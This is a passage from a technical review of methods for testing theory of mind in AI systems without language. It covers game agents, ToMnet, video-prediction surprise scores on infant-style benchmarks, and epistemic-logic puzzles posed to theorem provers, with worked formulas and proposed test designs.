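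A network that located treats for the player worked well on all the held-out trials. But when a network had to determine whether the opponent's view was blocked, accuracy on the held-out trials was only 40% to 52%, even though every other step followed a correct rule. The network received feedback only on the final choice of box, and many errors about the opponent's view can lead to the right box in training.

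Michelson and colleagues also tried using the same network for the player's own view and the opponent's. The idea comes from simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by using their own minds as a model, and it resembles the reasoning behind the goggles experiments. Sharing the network did not reliably help. One problem was that the player always saw everything, so it had no experience of missing an event. Blocking the player's view at random during training improved the player's predictions of which treats the opponent saw, but did not consistently help with the other steps.

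Another study had more success with held-out conditions. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) trained a small network only on first-order beliefs, such as where Anne thinks an object is. It then tested the network on second-order beliefs, such as where Sally thinks Anne thinks the object is, and on third-order beliefs. Guessing among three containers is right 33% of the time. The network was right about 56% to 79% of the time on second-order beliefs, depending on the set-up, and 46% to 69% on third-order ones. These scores are well above chance but well below its near-perfect score on first-order beliefs. An average over all the questions would hide these differences, which are the most informative part of the result.

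All of these were small networks that learned one narrow game from scratch. Their failures show that high accuracy in training is weak evidence that a model can track beliefs, but not that a large agent with experience of many games would fail too.

### A network that watches

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a network trained to watch other agents and predict what they would do. ToMnet uses a few of an agent's past games to summarize that agent's character, such as which objects it tends to seek. It produces a second summary from the current game so far, then combines both with the current state of the grid to give a probability for each possible next move.

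The agents that ToMnet observed were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. In an 11-by-11 maze, each earned a reward for stepping on a star and then reaching an object of a particular colour. An agent could see only a five-by-five window centred on itself, but it could remember what it had seen earlier. When it stepped on the star, the four coloured objects had a one-in-ten chance of instantly swapping places. If this happened outside the agent's window, the agent at first headed for the place where it had last seen its object. ToMnet saw the whole maze, including the swaps that the agent missed.

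Rabinowitz and colleagues used these swaps to build a version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent sees its preferred blue object, moves away to the star, and would then normally turn back to the left to collect the object. The researchers varied the length of the path so that the agent either could or could not see the blue object's original location when a swap happened. They measured the effect of the swap as the relative fall in the probability of turning back:

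fall = [p(left | no swap) − p(left | swap)] / p(left | no swap) × 100%

Suppose an agent turns left with probability 0.80 if there is no swap and 0.20 if it sees one. The probability then falls by 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%. If the agent misses the swap, the probability stays at 0.80 and the fall is zero. Rabinowitz and colleagues calculated this fall for the agents' actual behaviour and for ToMnet's predictions. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would change course after a nearby swap and carry on after a distant one.

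The researchers also tested swaps in randomly generated mazes, where no single move stands for going back. They therefore needed a measure of how much the whole set of move probabilities changed, and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the set of probabilities without a swap, Q is the set with one, and M is the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), in bits.

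The divergence is zero if the swap changes nothing and 1 bit if the two sets have no moves in common. If an agent has only two moves and the swap changes their probabilities from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.20 and 0.80, the divergence is 0.28 bits. A simpler measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, can become very large when a move is likely in one set but has a tiny probability in the other, which made the team's results noisier.

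ToMnet's predictions again followed the agents' behaviour, except that it predicted swaps just outside an agent's window would still affect the agent somewhat. These tests used 40 agents that ToMnet had not been trained on. The researchers made them from only ten separately trained networks, relabelling the colours to get four agents from each.

A version of ToMnet that never saw a swap in training made predictions with the same pattern, so it had not simply memorised what agents do after missing a swap. But it could still have learned a rule about distance. If each agent sees two squares in every direction, "agents react to things close to them" gives nearly the same predictions as "agents react to what they can see". A distance rule could also explain the blurred boundary.

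The team also trained ToMnet on a mixed population of agents, some of which saw only a three-by-three window and others as much as nine-by-nine. Only some of these agents could see an object three squares away, and ToMnet had to infer which ones from their past behavior. Its predictions differed between agents in the right way, which counts against a single distance rule. But it may still have learned a reaction range for each agent without representing sight at all. A maze with a wall between an agent and a nearby object would help to separate the two explanations.

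### Observers and players

ToMnet's output is already a prediction about another agent, so a tester can score it directly. But Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it to make these predictions. Its success shows that a network can learn what other agents see by observing them, given enough examples. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant who learned this way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. Aru and Vicente add that ToMnet receives complete information and never has to act, unlike an animal or a child.

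A player such as Labash and colleagues' subordinate only makes moves, so the tester has to infer from them what it knows about the rival. Those moves also depend on its rewards and how well it navigates, so a mistake can have several causes, but the tester can learn more from success. If an agent trained only to win a varied game shows the interaction in held-out conditions, it has learned to track its rivals without being trained to. This case matters most for the safety concern about systems that acquire models of others unintentionally.

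ToMnet and the subordinate both learned only from artificial agents. A person who leaves a room might forget where an object was or suspect that someone has moved it, but the agents in these experiments followed much simpler patterns. Passing such a test is therefore evidence that a network tracks what other programs see, but not that it can predict people.

### Knowing what others know and acting on it

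Labash and colleagues found signs that an agent can have information about a rival and fail to use it. They trained a linear classifier on the activity inside each agent's network to predict whether the dominant rival could see the food. The classifier was reliable for three of the four types of agent, although only one type played well.

Researchers who study language models similarly distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to report what others believe when asked, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act on that knowledge. The terms come from a 2025 paper by Matthew Riemer and colleagues. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks.

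EnactToM has 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household, where mostly two or three agents work together. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has some private information and can send only a few messages. One agent might have to put a bowl on a table while another in a different room has to know that it is there. Juneja and colleagues write these goals in a formal language, in which K_a(φ) means that agent a knows the fact φ. K_a(K_b(φ)) means that a knows that b knows φ, which has a depth of two. The maximum depth is three, and a program rejects any task whose depth does not match the one requested. When the team checked 50 tasks by hand, 49 had a valid depth.

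The team also ran each task with all the private information revealed to every agent. They discarded tasks that the agents still failed, because those failures would come from navigation or handling objects. Without this check, 51% of the tasks were physically unsolvable even with full information.

Juneja and colleagues tested seven frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-Pro. On the hard half of the benchmark, all seven scored 0.0% on completing the tasks but averaged 45.0% on direct questions about what other agents knew. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.0% counts a task only if the model completed it in all three of its runs, while the 45.0% is an average over single runs. Measured over single runs, the models completed between 3.3% and 8.3% of the hard tasks, with an average of 5.2%. When all three runs had to be correct, they averaged 16.4% on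 the direct questions. The gap is large by either standard, but the zero adds little information, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each independent run would succeed three times in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts.

The gap also depends on how the team chose the tasks. The program that wrote the hard tasks worked from examples, 90% of which were tasks that models had already failed to complete. For the standard tasks, 80% of the examples were failed tasks, and both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of the standard tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. These results support the claim that a model can be better at one of these abilities than the other, but they do not show that answering is always easier.

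In many failures, an agent had the crucial fact but did not pass it on in time. In one task, the agent that knew which cabinet to use told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. The researchers examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to the broader problem of agents mishandling what their partners knew or could do.

Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, found similar problems when agents had to communicate partly through movement, gaze and facial expression. In their task, one agent knows which of two boxes contains a reward and has to help or mislead a partner. Most of the 11 small vision-language models could not produce consistent signals, and their partners often ignored the signals they received. Yan and colleagues also measured how strongly each model favoured one box. If the reward is in the left box in 60% of trials,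 a partner that always picks left will be right 60% of the time, and its score can look like social skill. A game agent can have the same kind of bias, which is another reason to swap left and right across items.

### What carries over to agents without language

An agent without language can take only the functional half of such a test. Passing on held-out conditions is evidence that the agent both has the information and uses it. If the agent fails, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the information or does not act on it.

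A version of EnactToM's full-information check can narrow down why an agent fails. The tester cannot tell a grid agent what its rival believes, but can run rounds in which the rival is already walking towards the box it has chosen. The agent then does not need to work out what the rival saw. If it still goes to the wrong box, the problem lies in its navigation or its goals. The depth check also carries over, because a tester can confirm by computer that no strategy wins reliably if it ignores what the rival saw.

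The nearest substitute for asking a question is a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, like the one Labash and colleagues used. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes on a language model that moves through a grid with a key and a locked door. The probes estimate what the model represents about its current state, and a separate method infers from its choices which states it values. Together they help to show whether a bad move came from a wrong belief, a wrong preference or a failure to act on what the model represented. The study tests beliefs about the model's own situation, not another agent's, but the method could also work for a game agent because it does not require the model to answer questions.

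A probe can find information that the network never uses. In Labash and colleagues' game, the positions of the dominant and the food are already in the input, so a probe may be able to detect what the dominant sees even if this information doesn't affect the agent's moves. To check, the tester can change the network's internal activity so that the probe's output switches from "seen" to "not seen", without changing the game. If the agent then goes for food that it would otherwise have avoided, the information was guiding its behaviour.

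## Measuring surprise in models that predict video or movement

Unlike a game agent, a model that predicts video or movement takes no actions, but a tester can still learn something about its social knowledge from its prediction errors. If the model has learned that people reach for things they want, its prediction should be less accurate when someone reaches for something else. Researchers call the size of this error the model's surprise, a term that implies nothing about what the model experiences. They use this measure as psychologists use infants' looking times.

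### From prediction errors to a score

A trial usually begins with familiarisation clips, which show how an agent behaves. The tester then runs the model on an ending that fits this behaviour and, separately, on one that does not. At each frame the model predicts what comes next, and the tester measures how far the prediction was from what happened. For a model that predicts where pedestrians will walk, this is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. For V-JEPA, which predicts lists of numbers, it is the difference between the predicted list and the actual one.

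The tester next has to reduce the errors for each ending to one number, usually the average or the largest. With these invented errors, the two give opposite answers:

| Ending | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Unexpected | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.40 |

The model gets this pair right if the tester measures surprise by the average error, which is higher for the unexpected ending, but wrong if the tester uses the largest error. The spike in frame 3 might come from an object entering the picture, which is hard to predict but unrelated to the agent's goals. As with any readout, the tester should commit to one measure in advance.

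The final score is the share of pairs in the right order:

accuracy = (pairs in which the unexpected ending has the larger error) / (all pairs).

A model that gets three pairs out of four right scores 75%, and guessing gives 50%. Each comparison takes place within one model, so differences in the units that models use to measure error do not matter. A score far below 50% means the model has learned something that consistently favours the wrong ending.

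### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned a series of infant experiments into short animations that babies and machines can both watch. Simple shapes without eyes or limbs move around a grid seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials and then a test trial. There are five sets of tasks:

- Preferences: an agent keeps going to one of two objects, which stay in roughly the same places. The objects then swap places. The agent should follow its preferred object, not return to the old place.
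- Different agents: an agent shows a preference, and then either that agent or a newcomer goes to the other object. This should be surprising only for the first agent.
- Inaccessible goals: the agent goes to the object it did not prefer. This should be less surprising if walls now enclose its usual choice.
- Efficiency: an agent goes around a barrier to reach an object. When the barrier disappears or moves, the agent should take the new shortest path. A further task shows an agent that took detours for no reason, about which an observer should have no such expectation.
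- Instrumental actions: an agent fetches a key to remove a green barrier around an object. It should stop fetching the key when the barrier is gone or no longer in the way.

In most of these tasks, the unexpected ending looks more like the familiarisation trials than the expected ending does. A model that only predicts a repeat of those trials will therefore tend to score below chance.

Gandhi and colleagues also provide 28,000 training episodes, all with expected endings, which teach the parts of the problem separately. For example, some show an agent choosing between two objects right beside it, and others show an agent travelling to a single object. The test requires a model to combine what it learned from both.

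The team tested three neural networks based on ToMnet, the network that learns to predict other agents by watching them. Two predicted the agent's next action and one predicted the next video frame. They scored each ending by its largest error, having found that alternatives such as the average gave lower scores. The results, as percentages of pairs in the right order, were:

| Task | Action predictor, frames taken separately | Action predictor, frames taken in order | Video predictor |
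|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Different agents | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goals | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficiency: agent repeats its old path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficiency: detour lasts as long as the direct path | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Efficiency: agent that was inefficient before | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
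| Instrumental: barrier out of the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Instrumental: barrier sometimes blocks the object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

The video predictor averages 67% over the five task sets. Its scores on the individual sets suggest that it had mostly learned that agents go straight to an object. That rule gives near-perfect scores when the direct path is the right answer, but helps little when the answer depends on what a particular agent wants. In the preference task, the video predictor and one of the action predictors tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object. The other action predictor scored 26.3% because it had learned where the agent went rather than which object it went to.

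### How infants did on the same test

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The main experiment had 58 infants, with 47 to 49 in each of six tasks. The infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending in only two tasks, one where an agent abandoned its preferred object after the swap (barely significant, p = 0.049) and one where an efficient agent repeated a detour it no longer needed.

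The other four tasks showed no reliable difference. Stojnić and colleagues suggest reasons, including that the infants had no experience of how the key worked and that the newcomer appeared only in the expected ending, where it may have attracted attention. These explanations are plausible, but the benchmark's answer key still comes from earlier infant research and its designers' reasoning, so a model that gets everything right does not match the infants who took this test.

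Stojnić and colleagues also put the networks' and infants' scores on a common scale and measured the typical gap between them. The gap was 0.297 for the video predictor and 0.319 and 0.492 for the two action predictors. A hypothetical model that scored zero on every task came closer to the infants than any of the networks, with a gap of 0.143.

This comparison makes the networks look worse partly because the infants' preferences were weak. A model that predicts nothing would score all zeros, so its distance from the infants is the typical size of the infants' own scores. A network that strongly and correctly predicts efficient movement can therefore be further from the infants than this baseline. The preference task is better evidence of a real difference, because infants expected the agent to follow the object and none of the networks predicted this.

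Hein and Diepold report in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* that a video transformer, a newer type of network, matched the infants' results better than the earlier networks did, although an analysis of its errors still found problems.

### A model with theory of mind built in

In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) instead took the assumptions that the benchmark tests and wrote them directly into a statistical model. Every agent in the model has preferences among objects and a level of efficiency, and the model estimates both from the familiarisation trials.

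The model estimates an agent's preferences, in effect, by counting its choices. If the model starts by treating two objects as equally likely choices, and the agent clearly chooses the blue one eight times, the estimated probability that the agent will choose blue again rises to 9/10. If walls enclose the blue object, the model removes it from the options and recalculates.

Efficiency enters through a number β, which controls how strongly an agent favours cheaper routes:

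p(action) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal by that action).

Suppose a direct route takes 5 steps and a detour takes 7. An agent with β = 1 chooses the direct route with probability 0.88, while an agent with β = 0 chooses at random. Seeing an agent take pointless detours lowers the estimate of its β, which makes another detour less surprising.

The measure of surprise combines how much the test trial changes the model's estimate of the agent's goal, how much it changes the estimate of efficiency, and how badly the model explains the observed movement. The model scored between 94.9% and 99.7% on every task, including 99.7% on preferences.

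This result shows that the benchmark is solvable and that surprise scores can detect knowledge of goals and preferences when a model has it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied that knowledge, so the result does not show that a model can learn it from watching. They also gave the model the positions of agents and objects, so it did not have to extract them from video.

### AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a similar benchmark with 3D animations at about the same time. It also covers preferences and efficiency, and adds two kinds of inference. In one, an agent jumps while passing behind a screen, and the screen then falls to reveal either a wall or nothing that required a jump. In the other, an agent climbs a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but gives up on a second object when the obstacle is just as hard. The agent should then choose the first object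 when both are available.

Individual adults put 91% of the pairs in the right order. A version of ToMnet that predicts the agent's path scored 90%, but it relied on a shortcut. On preference trials where the less-preferred object was harder to reach, it scored 100%. When both objects were equally hard to reach, so that only the agent's preference could predict its choice, the model scored 57% and 67% on the two types of trial.

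When Shu and colleagues then held some material out of training, the network's accuracy fell to 65% on new types of trial and 71% on new scenarios. One held-out type included an agent that moved straight through a wall, and the network got only 5% of those pairs right. It had apparently learned that agents take short paths without learning that walls stop them. A second model, with a built-in planner and physics simulator, scored 94% on both held-out tests. Both models received exact positions in these tests, so poor vision can't explain the network's errors.

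### Surprise in a general video model

The networks in these benchmarks were trained on the benchmarks' own animations. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues showed in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) that surprise scores can also work on a model trained on ordinary video. They tested V-JEPA, which has no language, on pairs of films, one of which shows something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The model received the first few frames of a short window and predicted the rest, and then the window moved along the film. The model had no extra training for the test.

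V-JEPA picked out the impossible film 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of carefully matched computer-generated films. It scored 66% and 62% on two other sets. Garrido and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, which scored close to 50% on most properties but averaged 58% on one set's films testing whether objects need support. Those films must contain visual differences that help even an untrained network, so an untrained copy of the model is a better baseline there than 50%.

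These scores are also a best case, because the team chose the number of starting frames that gave the highest accuracy for each physical property. They report that using the same number for every property reduced V-JEPA's performance only slightly.

V-JEPA did much worse on *IntPhys 2* (2025), a newer benchmark with harder videos, moving cameras and more realistic lighting. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested three V-JEPA models and one other video model on it. All four scored between 50% and 54%, while people scored 96%. The method can reveal what a model has learned from video alone, but success with simple scenes may not carry over to complex ones.

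V-JEPA's short memory is a particular problem for social tests. The model that Garrido and colleagues tested processes clips of about three or four seconds. It did no better than untrained networks on tasks where an earlier clip contained essential information about the objects. In tests of preferences or false beliefs, the right prediction similarly depends on what an agent chose or saw earlier.

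### Error in the wrong place or at the wrong time

A model can score correctly even if its error came from something other than the event under test. To check for this in V-JEPA, Xu and Cai (2026, *Probing Where Surprise Happens*) marked the frames and parts of the image where the impossible event became visible. They then compared the usual score, averaged over all the model's predictions, with a local score from the marked parts alone.

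Averaging error over the whole image can hide a model's response to an impossible event. Suppose the event occupies 5 of 100 image patches and raises the error there by 0.10 compared with the matching possible video. If the error is 0.01 lower in each of the other 95 patches, the average difference is (5 × 0.10 − 95 × 0.01) / 100 = −0.0045. The overall score counts the pair as wrong, even though the model responded to the event. With the signs reversed, the score would count the pair as correct because of a difference in the background.

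Xu and Cai found both kinds of disagreement when they tested an early version of a V-JEPA model trained on video from cameras worn by young children. Of 150 pairs, both scores were right on 47 and both were wrong on 60. Only the local score was right on 24, and only the overall score was right on 19. Each score was right on fewer than half the pairs, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. The result for a similar model is more worrying. Its accuracy on whether objects move continuously was about 80% by the overall score, but 54% when Xu and Cai counted only the marked regions. The same change raised the accuracy of a larger model, trained on more varied video, from about 68% to 73% on that property.

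If a film shows someone leaving a room and later reaching into a cupboard, a large error when the door closes is no evidence of where the model predicts the person will reach. The tester should therefore also limit the measurement to the frames that show where the person is reaching.

Local scores can also mislead. In one pair, three models had larger errors in the marked region of the possible film. Xu and Cai suggest that this was because an object moved there only in the possible film. Both endings of a social test should therefore contain the same amount of movement, since a person who stands still may be easy to predict regardless of what the model has learned about people.

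Changes in appearance can also produce large prediction errors. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a model whose error rises when an object jumps to a new place. But *Two Actions from One State* (2026) found that, in one environment, this error was only 1.3 times as large as the error when something changed colour. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that, in another model, a colour change raised the error by 0.050, while giving the model the wrong action raised it by only 0.003. Those increases are relative to different baselines, however, and the raw error was larger for the wrong action. A tester should include an irrelevant change, such as a different shirt, and report how they chose the baseline.

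### Social events

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to use surprise scores to measure what V-JEPA, or a similar general video model, has learned about social events. The closest recent work tests systems that generate video from written prompts. *MindWorldBench* (2026) gives a generator an image and a description of what a character believes, then checks whether the character acts on that belief in the resulting video. *SVBench* (2025) tests generators on a wider range of social situations, including helping and joint attention. Both rely on language, so they do not show whether a model can learn about minds from video alone.

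A tester could fill this gap by extending the two-film cupboard test, in which a person either sees or misses a cup being moved. Adding a second ending to each version, with a reach into the new cupboard instead of the old one, gives four films. If E is the average error around the reach, the score is:

effect = [E(new | missed) − E(old | missed)] − [E(new | saw) − E(old | saw)].

Suppose the prediction errors are 0.50 and 0.40 when the person missed the move, and 0.41 and 0.48 when the person saw it. The effect is (0.50 − 0.40) − (0.41 − 0.48) = 0.17. If a model's error were higher for one cupboard by the same amount whether or not the person saw the move, the effect would be zero.

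Another reason to use four films is that V-JEPA computes the correct answer for the final frames from the whole clip, including the earlier part. Two films with identical endings can therefore have different correct answers, which would affect a comparison between them. Subtracting within each history removes any part of this difference that is the same for both reaches.

The whole story would have to fit into the few seconds the model can process. A score near zero would mean little unless the model had passed the basic checks, such as tracking the hidden cup.

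## Posing belief puzzles to theorem provers

Unlike a video predictor, a theorem prover can accept an exact statement of who believes what. Logicians write such statements in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, and have translated the Sally-Anne story and several older puzzles into it. Provers can solve the translated puzzles, but the translation usually supplies the knowledge that the test was meant to detect.

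### Knowledge as a set of possible worlds

Epistemic logic describes a situation by listing the ways things could be, called possible worlds. The formula K_a φ, used in EnactToM's goals, means "agent a knows φ". It is true if φ holds in every world that agent a cannot distinguish from the actual one. Someone in a windowless room cannot distinguish a world where it is raining from one where it is dry, so she does not know that it is raining.

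A public announcement is a true statement that everyone hears, and that everyone knows everyone has heard. It deletes every world in which the statement is false.

The muddy-children puzzle shows how much this simple operation can do. Ava and Ben have mud on their foreheads, and Cal does not. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then asks anyone who knows whether their own forehead is muddy to step forward. Nobody does. He asks again, and Ava and Ben step forward.

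Each child is either muddy (M) or clean (C), so there are eight possible worlds. The actual one is MMC, which lists Ava, Ben and Cal in that order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* solves the puzzle by treating each event as an announcement:

| Event | Worlds deleted | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 8 |
| Father says that at least one child is muddy | CCC | 7 |
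| Nobody steps forward | MCC, CMC, CCM | 4 |
| Ava and Ben step forward | MMM | 3 |

The second deletion lets Ava and Ben work out that they are muddy. In MCC, Ava would have seen two clean foreheads, realised at once that she was the muddy one, and stepped forward. Nobody did, so the children can rule out MCC, and CMC and CCM for the same reason. Ava had been unable to tell MMC from CMC. Now that CMC is gone, she knows she is muddy, and Ben can reason the same way about himself. Cal still can't tell MMC from MMM until the other two step forward.

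The father's statement matters even though every child can already see some mud. Before he speaks, Ava thinks she may be clean. If she were, Ben would see two clean foreheads and might think that nobody was muddy. Ava therefore does not know that Ben knows that someone is muddy. The announcement makes it common knowledge that someone is muddy, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

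The agents in this logic draw every valid conclusion from what they know, which real children do not do. Because of such idealisations, *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* questions whether epistemic logic can model how real people reason about each other's minds. A correct solution to the puzzle therefore does not predict what three real children would do.

### Writing down a false belief

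The operator K cannot express Sally's mistake, because a person can only know things that are true. Belief needs a weaker operator, B, which allows the actual world to be missing from those an agent considers possible. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) makes this change in a general model of how beliefs update, and treats logician Thomas Bolander's formalisation of the false-belief task as one case.

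Bolander's approach uses dynamic epistemic logic, which adds events to epistemic logic. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) describe a simplified version that records which agents can see each other. When someone acts, it makes two copies of every world, one in which the action has happened and one in which it has not. Agents who saw the action now consider only worlds where it happened, while the others still consider only worlds where it did not.

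In the Sally-Anne story, Sally puts the marble in the basket while both girls watch, so the model needs only one world. When she leaves, the two stop seeing each other. Anne then moves the marble to the box, and the model now needs two worlds, the actual one with the marble in the box and another with the marble still in the basket. Anne considers only the actual world possible, while Sally considers only the other one possible. The formula B_Sally In(marble, basket) is therefore true, although In(marble, box) is also true.

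Dissing and Bolander built this system into a humanoid robot with cameras. In 25 trials, 50 people who had never interacted with the robot played Sally and Anne. The robot identified the false belief every time, although in most trials someone had to repeat an action because the cameras had missed it.

The robot also passed a harder test with three people. While A is out of the room, B moves a cube from box 1 to box 2 and leaves. C moves it back to box 1. A then returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves. Both A and B correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, but each falsely believes that the other thinks it is in box 1. The team had not programmed the robot for this story.

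Standard versions of this logic can't handle someone who discovers a mistake. If Sally considers only worlds with the marble in the basket, an announcement that it is in the box deletes all of them. By the definition of B, she then believes every statement, including contradictions. Dissing and Bolander propose models that rank worlds by plausibility, so that an agent can fall back on a world she had thought unlikely.

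Other logics can express the same kind of story. *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (Braüner, 2013) formalises the Smarties task, in which a child finds something unexpected in a sweet tube and has to say what another child would think is inside. Braüner writes the reasoning as a proof that shifts to the other child's perspective.

### The wise men in Isabelle/HOL

The wise-men puzzle closely resembles the muddy-children puzzle. A king puts a white or black spot on each wise man's forehead and says that at least one is white. He then asks each man in turn whether he knows the colour of his own spot. If all but the last say no, the last knows that his spot is white.

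In *Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge*, Benzmüller and Reiche (2021) had a computer prove this for four men using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that, like Lean, checks every step. Isabelle/HOL has no built-in notion of knowledge or announcements, so they defined each formula as a function of the set of worlds not yet ruled out and the world where the formula is evaluated. An announcement passes a smaller set of worlds to the formula that follows it. The definitions take about 50 lines, and ordinary, unmodified provers can then work on the puzzle.

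Benzmüller and Reiche also had to state the facts of the puzzle as axioms. One is that the men have common knowledge that at least one spot is white. Twelve more describe what each man can see of each other man's spot. For example, it is common knowledge that if a's spot is not white, then b knows that it is not. The theorem is that after a, b and c have each announced that they do not know they have a white spot, d knows that he has one. The automatic proof uses only the six sight axioms in which a man sees someone who answers after him, so it does not depend on what d sees.

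The encoding is now in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle proofs. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) reports that the same method settles variants of the puzzle, including one with a false announcement. If a variant's conclusion does not follow, the software can find a countermodel, a specific set of worlds where the axioms hold and the conclusion fails.

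### Why a proof is not evidence about people

The tools that proved the wise-men theorem included conventional solvers, which apply fixed procedures and do not learn from data. These solvers could handle a puzzle that requires several layers of reasoning about other minds because Benzmüller and Reiche had written down who sees whom and what follows from seeing.

Dissing and Bolander say the robot will provably pass any false-belief task that involves only the kinds of action it supports, unless its perception fails. Here too, the guarantee comes from the rule for updating beliefs, which the designers supplied.

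A completed proof therefore shows that a prover can deduce consequences from rules about knowledge. This ability is worth testing, and matched pairs test it well. A tester can delete the axiom that b sees d, use a countermodel search to confirm that the conclusion no longer follows, and check that the prover stops finding proofs. But the prover would do equally well if K_a meant "machine a has a record that". The tester needs a readout that the axioms do not determine to find out whether the prover has learned anything about people.

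### How human language gets into provers

Before choosing such a readout, the tester should know what the prover could have learned from people. Besides its pre-training on mathematics and code, AlphaProof learned from practice problems drawn largely from human writing. Google DeepMind (2024) used its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting collection at 80 million problems. When a problem is very hard, AlphaProof can also train on variants of it while trying to solve it. A tester should turn this off to keep the weights fixed.

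DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has even closer ties to language. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general language model with 671 billion parameters. They used a related model, DeepSeek-V3, to generate reasoning about hard problems in ordinary language and break the problems into smaller goals, which a smaller prover solved. They then trained the new model on this reasoning joined to the finished proofs. Next, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 for any other. In one of its two modes, the finished model writes out its reasoning in words before the proof.

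Many newer systems also combine formal proof with language models. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several, including Seed-Prover 1.5, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and the other two solved all 12. Harmonic's Aristotle pairs a proof-search model with informal reasoning. Indirect tests are for provers that return only tactics, such as AlphaProof and NanoProof (Kripner and Straka).

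Even these provers encounter English words in Lean itself. Kripner and Straka report that Mathlib, Lean's main library, has more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. People chose their names, which proof steps use. *LeanDojo* (2023) explains that Lean groups names into nested categories and that tactics often use a short form, such as "mod_self". Many names are close to ordinary mathematical English. The system in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) relies on this by having a language model read a problem and suggest names to search for, such as "Nat.Prime" and "Function.Injective".

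Lean files also contain comments and docstrings, which describe definitions in plain English. A prover that trains on whole source files learns from these too, but one that trains only on proof states does not, because proof states keep names but omit comments and docstrings.

The three designs below use these facts. None appears to have been published as a test of social knowledge, so they are proposals.

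### Leaving out the social premise

The tester can state the Sally-Anne story in Lean without any rule that links what people see to what they do. The premises are that Sally put the marble in the basket, that Anne moved it to the box, and that Sally did not see the move. The goal is to prove that Sally looks somewhere.

To make progress, the prover has to name a place. Lean accepts either "basket" or "box" at this point and then asks for a proof that Sally looks there. The prover cannot complete that proof in either case, but the probabilities it gives to the two steps show which it favours. The tester compares them with a version in which Sally did see the move:

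preference = log₂ [p(basket) / p(box)]

effect = preference(move unseen) − preference(move seen).

Suppose the prover gives "basket" a probability of 0.06 and "box" 0.02 when Sally missed the move, and gives both 0.04 when she saw it. The preferences are 1.58 bits and 0 bits, so the effect is the difference, 1.58 bits. If the prover favoured "basket" only because the premises mention it first, the preference would be the same in both versions and the effect would be zero.

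The tester can instead measure search effort. Since the search would never succeed, the tester sets a fixed limit on it and measures how much of the search the prover devotes to each place. AlphaProof and NanoProof also estimate how many steps remain in a proof, and the tester could compare these estimates for the two goals.

The two versions differ by a "not", and that alone could change the prover's output. The tester should therefore repeat the test with every name replaced by a meaningless symbol. Without a rule about seeing, only the names make the story about people, so any effect that remains after the replacement must come from the form of the statements. If some of the effect disappears, that part is evidence that the prover has learned something from human language.

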